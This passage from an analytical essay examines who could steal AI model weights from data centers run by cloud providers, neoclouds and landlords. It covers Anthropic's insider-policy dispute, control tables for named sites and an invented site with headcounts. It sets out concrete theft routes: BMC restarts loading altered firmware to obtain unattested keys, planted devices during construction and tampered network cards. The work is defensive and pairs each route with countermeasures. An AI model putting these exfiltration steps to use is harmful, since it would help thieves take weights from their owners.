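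Karnofsky answered that authorization still matters, because a company can have very good or very poor protection against people with authorized access. He also guessed, without confidence, that someone who could log in to the same machine but had no permission to read the weights would find them hard to steal. Habryka came to accept part of this, agreeing that someone may have permission to use weights on one machine but not to copy them to another, and that copying them would still be a security incident. He lowered his estimate to hundreds of people with both the opportunity and a motive, or perhaps only tens, depending on whom the partners had authorized.

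Neither man had a list of names, so none of these figures is more than an informed guess. A cloud company could produce a better one from its records, by counting the people who can:

- enter a room where the lab's servers stand;
- log in to those servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs);
- change the software or network settings that the servers depend on;
- order someone else to do any of this without approval from outside their own team.

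The last group is probably small, but it matters most to Habryka's argument. Controls such as escorts and two-person approval work badly against a manager who can direct both people.

### Would a cloud company do it?

Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, where managers committed fraud despite the enormous consequences of getting caught.

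Max Hodak replied, in a Twitter exchange that Habryka quoted, that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that getting caught would permanently damage Microsoft. He thought the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers was about zero.

Habryka gave an example of how the theft might still pay. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, that stealing weights makes Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value, so the theft pays off on average if discovery would cost less than 30% of that value. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, discovery has to cost less than 6%.

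The result depends heavily on the chance of detection, and Habryka did not say how he chose 10%. The cloud company keeps the door logs, camera footage and network records, so Anthropic might well notice nothing. But several people would have to take part, and the company's own researchers would have to use a competitor's model without anyone asking where it came from. Any of them could report it. The calculation also assumes that the company makes the decision, but the executive who gives the order is the one who risks prison. Habryka thought the theft was not a good bet at the time.

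The motive affects how much danger Anthropic is in, but it matters little to whether Anthropic kept its promise, because the standard lists corporate espionage teams by type and doesn't exempt those that are unlikely to try.

### Which steps are about wording and which about security

| Step | Kind of question | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The promise covers espionage teams at cloud providers | Wording | Fairly well, though Anthropic never defined "insider" clearly |
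| The weights are on the providers' machines | Fact | Well; Anthropic lists ASL-3 models on all three clouds |
| An executive could get a team to those machines | Security | Plausible, since the provider runs the doors and records; no public test |
| The team could then read the weights | Security | Uncertain; it depends on the server and on who holds the keys |

A commenter disputed the last step, arguing that physical access to one of Amazon's Nitro servers does not give someone access to the customer data on it, because the servers have no administrator login that reaches that data. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that a mildly sophisticated team could break into a typical rack.

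Each side is partly right, because the evidence for Nitro covers administrators but not people who open the servers. Neither side showed how Anthropic's weights were protected on any particular server. If the weights were unencrypted in memory, Habryka's conclusion would be hard to dispute. If Anthropic held the keys and the memory was protected against physical attack, an executive's order would not be enough to obtain them.

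Another commenter raised a problem that remains even if the exclusion is reasonable. Criminal groups often get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access, so the commenter doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organized cybercrime, which the policy covers, if the policy leaves out many technical employees as possible thieves. The same problem applies to cloud staff. The policy still covers a gang that bribes a technician, because Anthropic's list excludes attacks through compromised insiders only when a state is behind them. An assessor should therefore ask which routes to the weights are protected as well as which attackers the lab has in mind.

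### What Anthropic has changed since

Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for major compute providers, use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider", in that order of preference. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the policy's next version.

Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. It no longer contains the list of covered attackers, the footnote on insiders, or the requirement to document how models on a partner's systems meet the standard. It also does not define "insider" or mention compute providers' staff. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, although "specifics may change", and will describe them in regular risk reports.

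Anthropic repeated the old wording in its February risk report, three months after the dispute. It still counted corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers and still excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined by their access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase Karnofsky had been unable to explain.

Anthropic's explanation for the exclusion had changed, however. In May 2025 it argued that the risk did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them and against the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". An assessor can take that as an admission that someone with the right access might succeed.

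The same report lists ten notable controls on model weights. Most govern people who log in, for example by requiring hardware security keys, a second person's approval and Anthropic-managed devices. Limits on outgoing traffic and rules about where weights may be stored would also hinder a thief, but a cloud provider may run the systems that enforce them. None of the ten concerns cameras, entry to server halls or memory encryption. Anthropic redacted part of this material for public safety, so such measures may exist.

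Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on changes to the policy since February, with headings on capability thresholds, reporting dates, redactions and governance but none on insiders.

In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends SL4 for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, but adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Google, Microsoft and Amazon were all bound by such a regime, Anthropic would have a stated reason to trust them as hosts. Until then, the recommendation implies treating a cloud company that builds competing models as a possible thief.

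The same recommendation covers "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", up to the company's chief executive. "Other insiders" could include a cloud provider's staff, but the suggested controls refer only to employees and contractors.

The new policy also makes it harder to say that Anthropic has broken a promise. Habryka could compare the earlier policy's fixed list of attackers with what he knew about data centers, but version 3.4 lets Anthropic change its protections as long as they remain at least as strong and it reports noteworthy changes. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships for consistency with the policy, but the policy sets no standard for a partner's staff.

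Anthropic has since dealt with misuse of its models by people who were neither its employees nor complete outsiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip arrived in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took any weights, so the case is weak evidence about theft from a data center, but it shows why a promise that covers only "employees" and "outsiders" can miss people who are neither.

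### Asking other labs the same question

The ambiguity matters less for a company that runs its own data centers. Google's framework calls for defenses against insiders, and at a site that Google operates, the people who repair the servers mostly work for Google or its contractors. The ambiguity returns whenever such a company rents computing. Meta, for example, has its own data centers but also buys computing from Nebius. If Meta put model weights on Nebius machines, an assessor would have to ask whether Meta's security commitments cover a Nebius technician as an insider, as an outside attacker, or not at all.

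A lab can avoid the argument by leaving the word "insider" out of its commitments. It could instead state separately, for its own employees, its cloud provider's staff and the building's staff, whether it claims to stop:

- one person who has only their ordinary access;
- two people who cooperate;
- a manager who can direct others and alter the records.

An assessor can test each claim at a particular site. To test the claim about the manager, the assessor should look for a step that the provider's executives cannot order anyone to skip, such as the release of a decryption key that only the lab holds. If the provider controls every step, the lab is relying on the provider's honesty and should say so.

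## Real sites assessed layer by layer

The control tables in this section cover five arrangements between AI companies and the firms that host them. "Not public" means an assessor would have to get the answer from the companies.

### Stargate Abilene

Stargate is OpenAI's program of very large data centers, and its first site is in Abilene, Texas. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists Abilene under "direct builds", but names Oracle, Crusoe, the developer Lancium, and the investors Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure alongside OpenAI. The industry directory Data Center Observer lists Lancium as the owner of the land and the electrical infrastructure. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a site profile by the research organization Epoch AI.

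| Layer | Title | Contractual right | Technical ability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Lancium, according to one directory | Not public | Probably Lancium, and whoever runs the on-site gas plant | County deed records would confirm the owner |
| Buildings | Probably a company set up by Crusoe and its investors | Probably Oracle, as tenant | Probably Crusoe | Permits; Crusoe's announcements |
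| Chips | Oracle | OpenAI has use | Not public | Oracle's statements to investors |
| Network, firmware and BMCs | Not public | Not public | Probably Oracle | None public |

In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that it had "delivered" six of the eight buildings to the customer, OpenAI. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips but does not operate the building. An assessor would also want to know whether OpenAI received the administrator passwords or only a login to a cluster that Oracle still runs.

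Satellite images show another risk at Abilene, where construction crews worked beside a running cluster. In September 2025 the first building was running while trucks and construction equipment were still at the second. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings opened around the start of November 2026, so the overlap lasted about 13 months.

The crews are probably still nearby, because Microsoft took over an expansion next door after OpenAI and Oracle pulled out. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* gives expected opening dates of September and November 2027 for the expansion's two buildings. Crusoe is therefore working on neighboring land for two companies with competing models, and an assessor should check whether the sites share a gate, a guard company or a substation.

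### OpenAI's Ohio lease

OpenAI has a 20-year lease in Ohio from SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Nvidia is backing the lease financially. The lease establishes little beyond OpenAI being the tenant, and no one can say with confidence that OpenAI is the tenant at Abilene.

| Layer | Title | Contractual right | Technical ability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Probably SB Energy, or a landowner above it | OpenAI, as tenant | Not public | Lease; county deed records |
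| Chips | Not public | Probably OpenAI | Not public | Equipment lease or financing statement, if there is one |
| Network, firmware and BMCs | Not public | Not public | Not public | None public |

Sources differ on the size of the site. Some may count only the leased capacity, and others everything the developer hopes to build. Announcements can also combine sites. OpenAI once gave a joint figure of 1.5 gigawatts for Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, although Epoch AI expected Lordstown to reach no more than 0.3 gigawatts. An assessor should first get the list of buildings from the lease, because it shows whether the tenant shares the campus with others.

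As with Google's guarantees of Anthropic's rent, an assessor should check whether Nvidia could take over the lease and whether its engineers would repair the servers.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26, 2026 for its stock market listing, introduced a strategy called Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, summed up the strategy as "essentially standing up its own data centers". According to the article, partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing.

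The prospectus describes something closer to renting than owning. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes its aim as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic leases the chips directly, and others operate the buildings on its behalf. The prospectus names Fluidstack, a British neocloud, as a provider of development and operations services. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the revised version repeats a sentence about what will happen "as our dedicated infrastructure comes online". "Dedicated" means only that nobody else uses the infrastructure, though "our" could be misread as saying that Anthropic owns it.

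Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's leases signed by June 30 but not yet begun at about $321.4 billion, or 667 times as much. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is six months of spending and the second is years of future rent. They are still good evidence that other companies will hold title to most of what Anthropic uses, though they don't show who will run it.

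The confusion predates the prospectus. In November 2025 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the first large build-out that Anthropic had "taken on directly", but on the same day Fluidstack (2025) announced that it was building those data centers for Anthropic, in New York and Texas.

Lake Mariner, in New York, is probably one of these sites. It is the Niagara County property in the lease that TeraWulf published. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* adds information about some of the higher layers.

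| Layer | Title | Contractual right | Technical ability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Somerset Operating Company, the landlord | Lake Mariner Data, as tenant | Not public | TeraWulf's published lease |
| Buildings | Probably TeraWulf's companies | Fluidstack, as tenant | Probably TeraWulf or Fluidstack | TeraWulf's statements; satellite images |
| Chips | AI XPV Platform | Probably Anthropic | Probably Fluidstack's technicians | Epoch AI |
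| Network, firmware and BMCs | Not public | Not public | Not public | None public |

The name Anthropic appears once, preceded by "probably". One building was operating by the end of May 2026, and Epoch AI expected a second by the end of October and a third by March 2027. Construction crews would therefore still be on site during an assessment this winter.

The firms differ from site to site, so an assessment of Lake Mariner can't substitute for assessments of the others. Macquarie, an Australian investment firm, announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). Funds run by Macquarie will own Theseus with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Hut 8 leases the River Bend site in Louisiana to Fluidstack for 15 years, according to Lockwood.

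Some of the sites may never exist. In the revised prospectus, Anthropic's commitments of every kind total about $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion is conditional or can be terminated. One condition is that the partner finds financing. About $34.9 billion of a deal with Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure its own lease. So for roughly a quarter of the total, an assessor might be examining a contract whose building or operator is still uncertain.

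### Anthropic on SpaceX's chips

SpaceX, the rocket company, also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center. Forlini reports that Anthropic signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion between May and October 2026 to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns.

| Layer | Title | Contractual right | Technical ability | Evidence |
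|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Not public for the machines Anthropic uses | Probably SpaceX | Probably SpaceX | County deed records, once the sites are known |
| Chips | SpaceX | Anthropic has use | Probably SpaceX's technicians | Prospectuses of both companies |
| Network, firmware and BMCs | Probably SpaceX | Not public | Probably SpaceX | None public |

If the guesses in this table are right, SpaceX, a competitor of Anthropic, holds nearly every layer. A thief at SpaceX might leave traces only in SpaceX's own records, whereas a thief at Oracle would leave traces at Abilene in door logs that Crusoe probably keeps. Habryka's argument about cloud executives therefore applies more strongly to SpaceX than to the companies he wrote about, unless Anthropic holds the encryption keys or has its own sensors in the data halls.

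SpaceX has a good reason to act responsibly. Its largest customer, which Bloomberg reported is Anthropic, accounted for $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

But either side can cancel the contract on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. The agreement described there covers two clusters, costs $1.25 billion a month and runs to May 2029. There are now two agreements, which together will cost Anthropic roughly $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Either side can give notice from January 2027 under one and from March 2027 under the other. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX capacity first, because short-term computing costs more and Anthropic says it plans to replace it.

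The 90 days after notice would be the riskiest time for the weights, because SpaceX would no longer have Anthropic's business to lose, while Anthropic's models might still be running on its machines. Anthropic should move its most valuable weights out before it gives notice, if it can, and have its own staff watch the drives being erased. If SpaceX gives notice first, Anthropic won't be able to move the weights beforehand.

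What Anthropic runs there is not public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, company-wide, less than a third of the $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers and most went on research and development. If the SpaceX machines follow the same pattern, much of the work on them is the kind that confidential computing protects least well, such as training across many servers.

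### Meta's Hyperion

Meta is building the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that a joint venture would own it, with funds managed by Blue Owl holding 80% and Meta 20%. The expected cost of about $27 billion covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. Meta leases the campus back for four years at a time, with options to extend.

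According to the announcement, Meta would provide construction and property management. Fortune (2025) and Business Standard also describe Meta as the operator. These sources agree, but they describe a plan, since nobody has run a server hall there yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* lists no working AI chips at the site as of November 27, 2026, and expects the buildings to start operating around the end of 2028.

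"Property management" is also narrower than "operation". It normally covers the building's upkeep and could leave guards, cleaning and cooling repairs to contractors. Meta has run its own data centers for 15 years and will probably keep the important jobs in-house, but the announcement includes no commitment to do so.

| Layer | Title | Contractual right | Technical ability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
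| Land and power | Laidley, a company that the joint venture owns | Laidley holds the power contract; Meta will be the tenant | Meta, as property manager; the utility can cut the supply | Filings with state regulators |
| Buildings and cooling | Joint venture | Meta, under four-year leases | Builders now; Meta later | Meta's announcement |
| Chips | Meta, once installed | Meta | Probably Meta's staff and contractors | Epoch AI |
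| Network, firmware and BMCs | Joint venture owns some "connectivity infrastructure"; the rest probably Meta | Probably Meta | Probably Meta | None public |

The phrase "connectivity infrastructure" may mean only the fiber and ducts that lead into the campus. The lease should show whether it also includes any switches.

If Meta leaves, the joint venture would sell the campus and repay the bondholders first, and Meta would make up any shortfall, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that asked Louisiana's regulators to investigate the deal. Unlike in a default, Meta would be choosing to leave, so it would have time to remove its machines. Outside investors own most of Hyperion but have almost no way to get the weights, the reverse of the SpaceX deal.

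According to the financial magazine IFR, the auditor EY called Meta's judgment about control of the joint venture "especially challenging" to review. EY was considering power over a company's finances. It is easier for a security assessor to establish who controls physical access to a site, at least once the site is built.

For now, the people who can reach the future server halls are builders. Jain, in *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*, names Turner, DPR and Mortenson as general contractors. The campus has grown since the joint venture began, and Louisiana Economic Development expects 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones, according to *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Meta's commissioning and handover checks will matter more to Hyperion's security than anything Blue Owl does.

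### What public records reveal

Each kind of record exists because somebody needed a particular answer, and few of them needed to know who can open a server.

| Record | What it shows well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Who leases what from whom, for how long, and who guarantees the rent | Technicians, passwords, and contracts too small to matter to investors |
| Permits | Facility owner, address, generators, sometimes floor plans | Anything that changed after the application |
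| Satellite and drone images | Building progress, cooling, substations, parked cars | Whose name is on the lease or on the badges |
| Epoch AI's site profiles | Chip owner and likely user | Building owner and, usually, every operator |

#### Filings

Other companies' filings are often more useful than the lab's own. Anthropic's prospectus gives totals, while SpaceX and TeraWulf disclose the terms of particular deals because those deals are large for them. Cape Fear Advisors pieced together one purchase of chips for Anthropic from the filings of four other companies. An assessor should search suppliers' documents for the lab's name, then search for the project companies' names, since a search for "Anthropic" or "Meta" won't find a company called AI XPV Platform or Laidley.

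A bond's rating report might name the facility operator when the lease doesn't. Rating agencies assess a data center's manager and operator separately from the tenant, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), and a weak operator can hold down the rating. The agencies are concerned with missed rent and outages, however, so a good assessment is little evidence of protection against theft.

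#### Permits and images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how an outsider can count the fans on a data center's cooling units from the air to estimate how much power its computers use. At Abilene, six sources put the power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147 after comparing them. The method works less well on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

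Permit applications name the owner and sometimes include blueprints, as the air-quality applications at Abilene do. Attackers can read them as easily as assessors can. A tenant should look up the site's permits and, if they show the halls and cable routes, assume an intruder knows the layout.

None of this establishes who uses a site. Epoch AI says the arrangement between an AI developer and a cloud company for a given data center is "often secret". It also estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%).

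#### Owner and user fields

Epoch AI's profiles have one field for the chip owner and one for the user. In the Lake Mariner profile, last updated in August 2026, the first field is labeled only "owner", although the text makes clear that it means the owner of the chips. Profiles updated in November use "chip owner". Hyperion's profile lists Meta in both fields, so the investors who own 80% of the buildings are not listed in either.

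Epoch AI also separates owners from users in its wider data. *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner and includes the caveat that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, while *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers a separate estimate of who uses them. Both are useful for filling in the owner and user columns of a control table. Recording who has the technical ability to control the chips requires a third column for the operator, and probably more than one.

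#### Why the important rows stay empty

Satellite images can't show who has a site's passwords. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments has no reason to tell investors about a contract for 30 repair technicians, which is worth a few million dollars a year. Staff and subcontractors also change more often than permits or prospectuses do, and publishing a list of people with access to the management network would help anyone who wanted to bribe one of them.

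Job advertisements are probably the best public clue. If a neocloud is hiring server technicians in a small town with one data center, its employees are likely to open the machines there. The advertisement would not show who holds the BMC passwords, since BMC administrators can work anywhere.

### One invented site, with everyone counted

Where the companies do cooperate, an assessor can count the people who can reach a machine. The site below and any headcount without a cited source are invented. Unlike Anthropic, the lab in this example owns its chips.

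- One building holds 200 megawatts of servers, all for one lab.
- The landlord owns the land and building and runs the power, cooling and doors. It hires the guards, the cleaners and a cooling contractor.
- A builder put up the building for the landlord.
- A neocloud rents the building. It repairs the lab's servers and runs the network and the baseboard management controllers (BMCs).
- The lab runs the operating system from its own offices and has nobody on site.
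- The weights are encrypted on the drives. The lab's key service sends each server the key when it starts, without attestation, and the weights then sit unencrypted in memory.

Here, a person can "reach a machine" if they can get to it unescorted or control it through the BMC. The count leaves out the lab's own employees.

| Who | Employer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Facility engineers | Landlord | 20 |
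| Badge-system administrators | Landlord | 4 |
| Guards | Guard company | 16 |
| Cooling technicians | Cooling contractor | 6 |
| Cleaners | Cleaning company | 8 |
| Server technicians | Neocloud | 30 |
| Cabling crew | Neocloud's subcontractor | 6 |
| Remote administrators | Neocloud | 12 |

The total is 102 people at six firms, only one of which has a contract with the lab. It includes the badge administrators because they can issue themselves a card.

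The estimate of 90 people, excluding remote administrators, is plausible. Nscale's planned Monarch campus would have 645 on-site jobs for 1.35 gigawatts, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*, which is equivalent to 96 at a site of this size. Louisiana's figures for Hyperion would imply only 40 people, but a very large campus needs fewer people per megawatt.

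#### Normal operation

The easiest way to get the weights takes only one remote administrator, who never has to visit the site. The administrator restarts a server through its BMC and loads an altered operating system. The lab's key service can't detect the change, so it sends the key. The altered system then decrypts the weights and sends them out over a network that the neocloud also runs, while the lab sees a restart.

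If the lab changed one contract term so that it held the BMC passwords and opened access for one repair at a time, the count would fall from 102 people to 90, still at six firms. The drop is small, but the change would remove the route that required the least effort and left the fewest traces. A thief would then have to be in the building or wait for a repair that the lab had approved.

A different term would lower the count far more. If the neocloud's lease let only its own technicians into the halls without an escort, the count would fall from 102 to 46, leaving the 30 technicians, the 12 remote administrators and the four badge administrators, from only two firms. But the remote administrator could still carry out the theft as before. A lab that could get only one of these terms should choose the one on BMC passwords, even though it lowers the count less.

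#### Construction

Now suppose the landlord opens half of the building, with the normal staff already at work there, while the builder finishes the rest. Scaling Monarch's figure of 4,375 construction workers by capacity would give about 320 people for the unfinished 100 megawatts. Assume that they work for 15 firms and that their badges open every interior door until the final handover.

The count rises to 422 people at 21 firms. Among insiders, a remote administrator still has the easiest route, but an outsider now has an easy one too. The outsider can take a job with one of 15 subcontractors, use a badge that opens too many doors, and attach a device behind a rack in a few minutes.

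A lease term that puts the builder's crews on a separate badge system, behind a solid wall and with their own entrance, brings the figures back to 102 and six. The landlord has to accept it before construction starts, because moving an entrance later is expensive, but the lab may not have chosen the site before construction starts.

#### Repair

A faulty batch of network cards must be replaced in 1,000 servers. The server maker hires a service partner, whose 10 engineers work in the halls for a month without escorts. That brings the count to 112 people at seven firms.

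This time an outsider's easiest way in may be to alter or swap a card before it reaches the site. If 15 warehouse workers and 10 courier staff handle the cards, the total is 137 people at nine firms, including those 25, who have never seen the building.

The lab can require two of its own people to read every card's firmware in a locked room before anyone installs the card. At five minutes a card, 1,000 cards would take the pair about a week. This would remove most of the 25 handlers from the count, which would return to 112 and seven. The check would miss an extra chip soldered to a card, so the lab should also compare a few cards with the maker's photographs.

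#### Default

The neocloud runs out of money, and its lender uses its step-in rights to bring in another operator with 30 technicians and 12 administrators. The lender also sends four advisers to inspect the site. Both operators have access during a 30-day handover, which brings the number of people with access to 148, at eight firms.

The main threat is a neocloud administrator who has just been told that their job is ending and still knows the shared BMC password. The administrator could steal by the same route as during normal operation, but now has less to lose, and the people who might notice a strange restart are busy or leaving.

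The existing contracts may not help. Clifford Chance advises that an unrelated company should need the landlord's consent to take over a data center lease, with that consent tied to a credit rating or a net worth test. These conditions check whether the new tenant can pay the rent, but they don't cover whom it employs or give the lab a vote on the transfer.

Suppose the lab's contract lets it approve the replacement and keep the servers off during the handover. The memory is then empty and the drives are encrypted, so 148 people can reach the machines but none of them can read the weights. Somebody could still plant malicious firmware, so the lab has to change every BMC password and check the firmware before its key service sends out any keys. Once the old operator and the advisers have gone, the number of people who can reach the machines falls back to 102, at six firms.

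The 30-day shutdown would cost about $85 million in idle hardware. That figure spreads the building's $5.2 billion of servers and networking over five years, using Epoch AI's estimate of about $26 billion per gigawatt. Many labs would probably cut the shutdown to a few days, or move the most valuable weights to another site and keep the rest running.

| Situation | People and firms before | Term changed | People and firms after | Who has to agree |
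|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 102 at 6 | Lab holds the BMC passwords | 90 at 6 | Neocloud |
| Normal operation | 102 at 6 | Only the neocloud's technicians enter unescorted | 46 at 2 | Neocloud and landlord |
| Construction | 422 at 21 | Builder's crews get their own badges and entrance | 102 at 6 | Landlord and builder |
| Repair | 137 at 9 | Lab checks every card first | 112 at 7 | Neocloud |
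| Default | 148 at 8 | Lab approves the successor; servers stay off | 102 at 6, after the handover | Neocloud, its lender and probably the landlord |

The lab needs only the neocloud's agreement to get the BMC passwords and the card check, and could ask for both this month. The default term needs the lender's signature, which is easiest to get before the loan closes, while the lender still wants the lab as a customer to make the project look safe.
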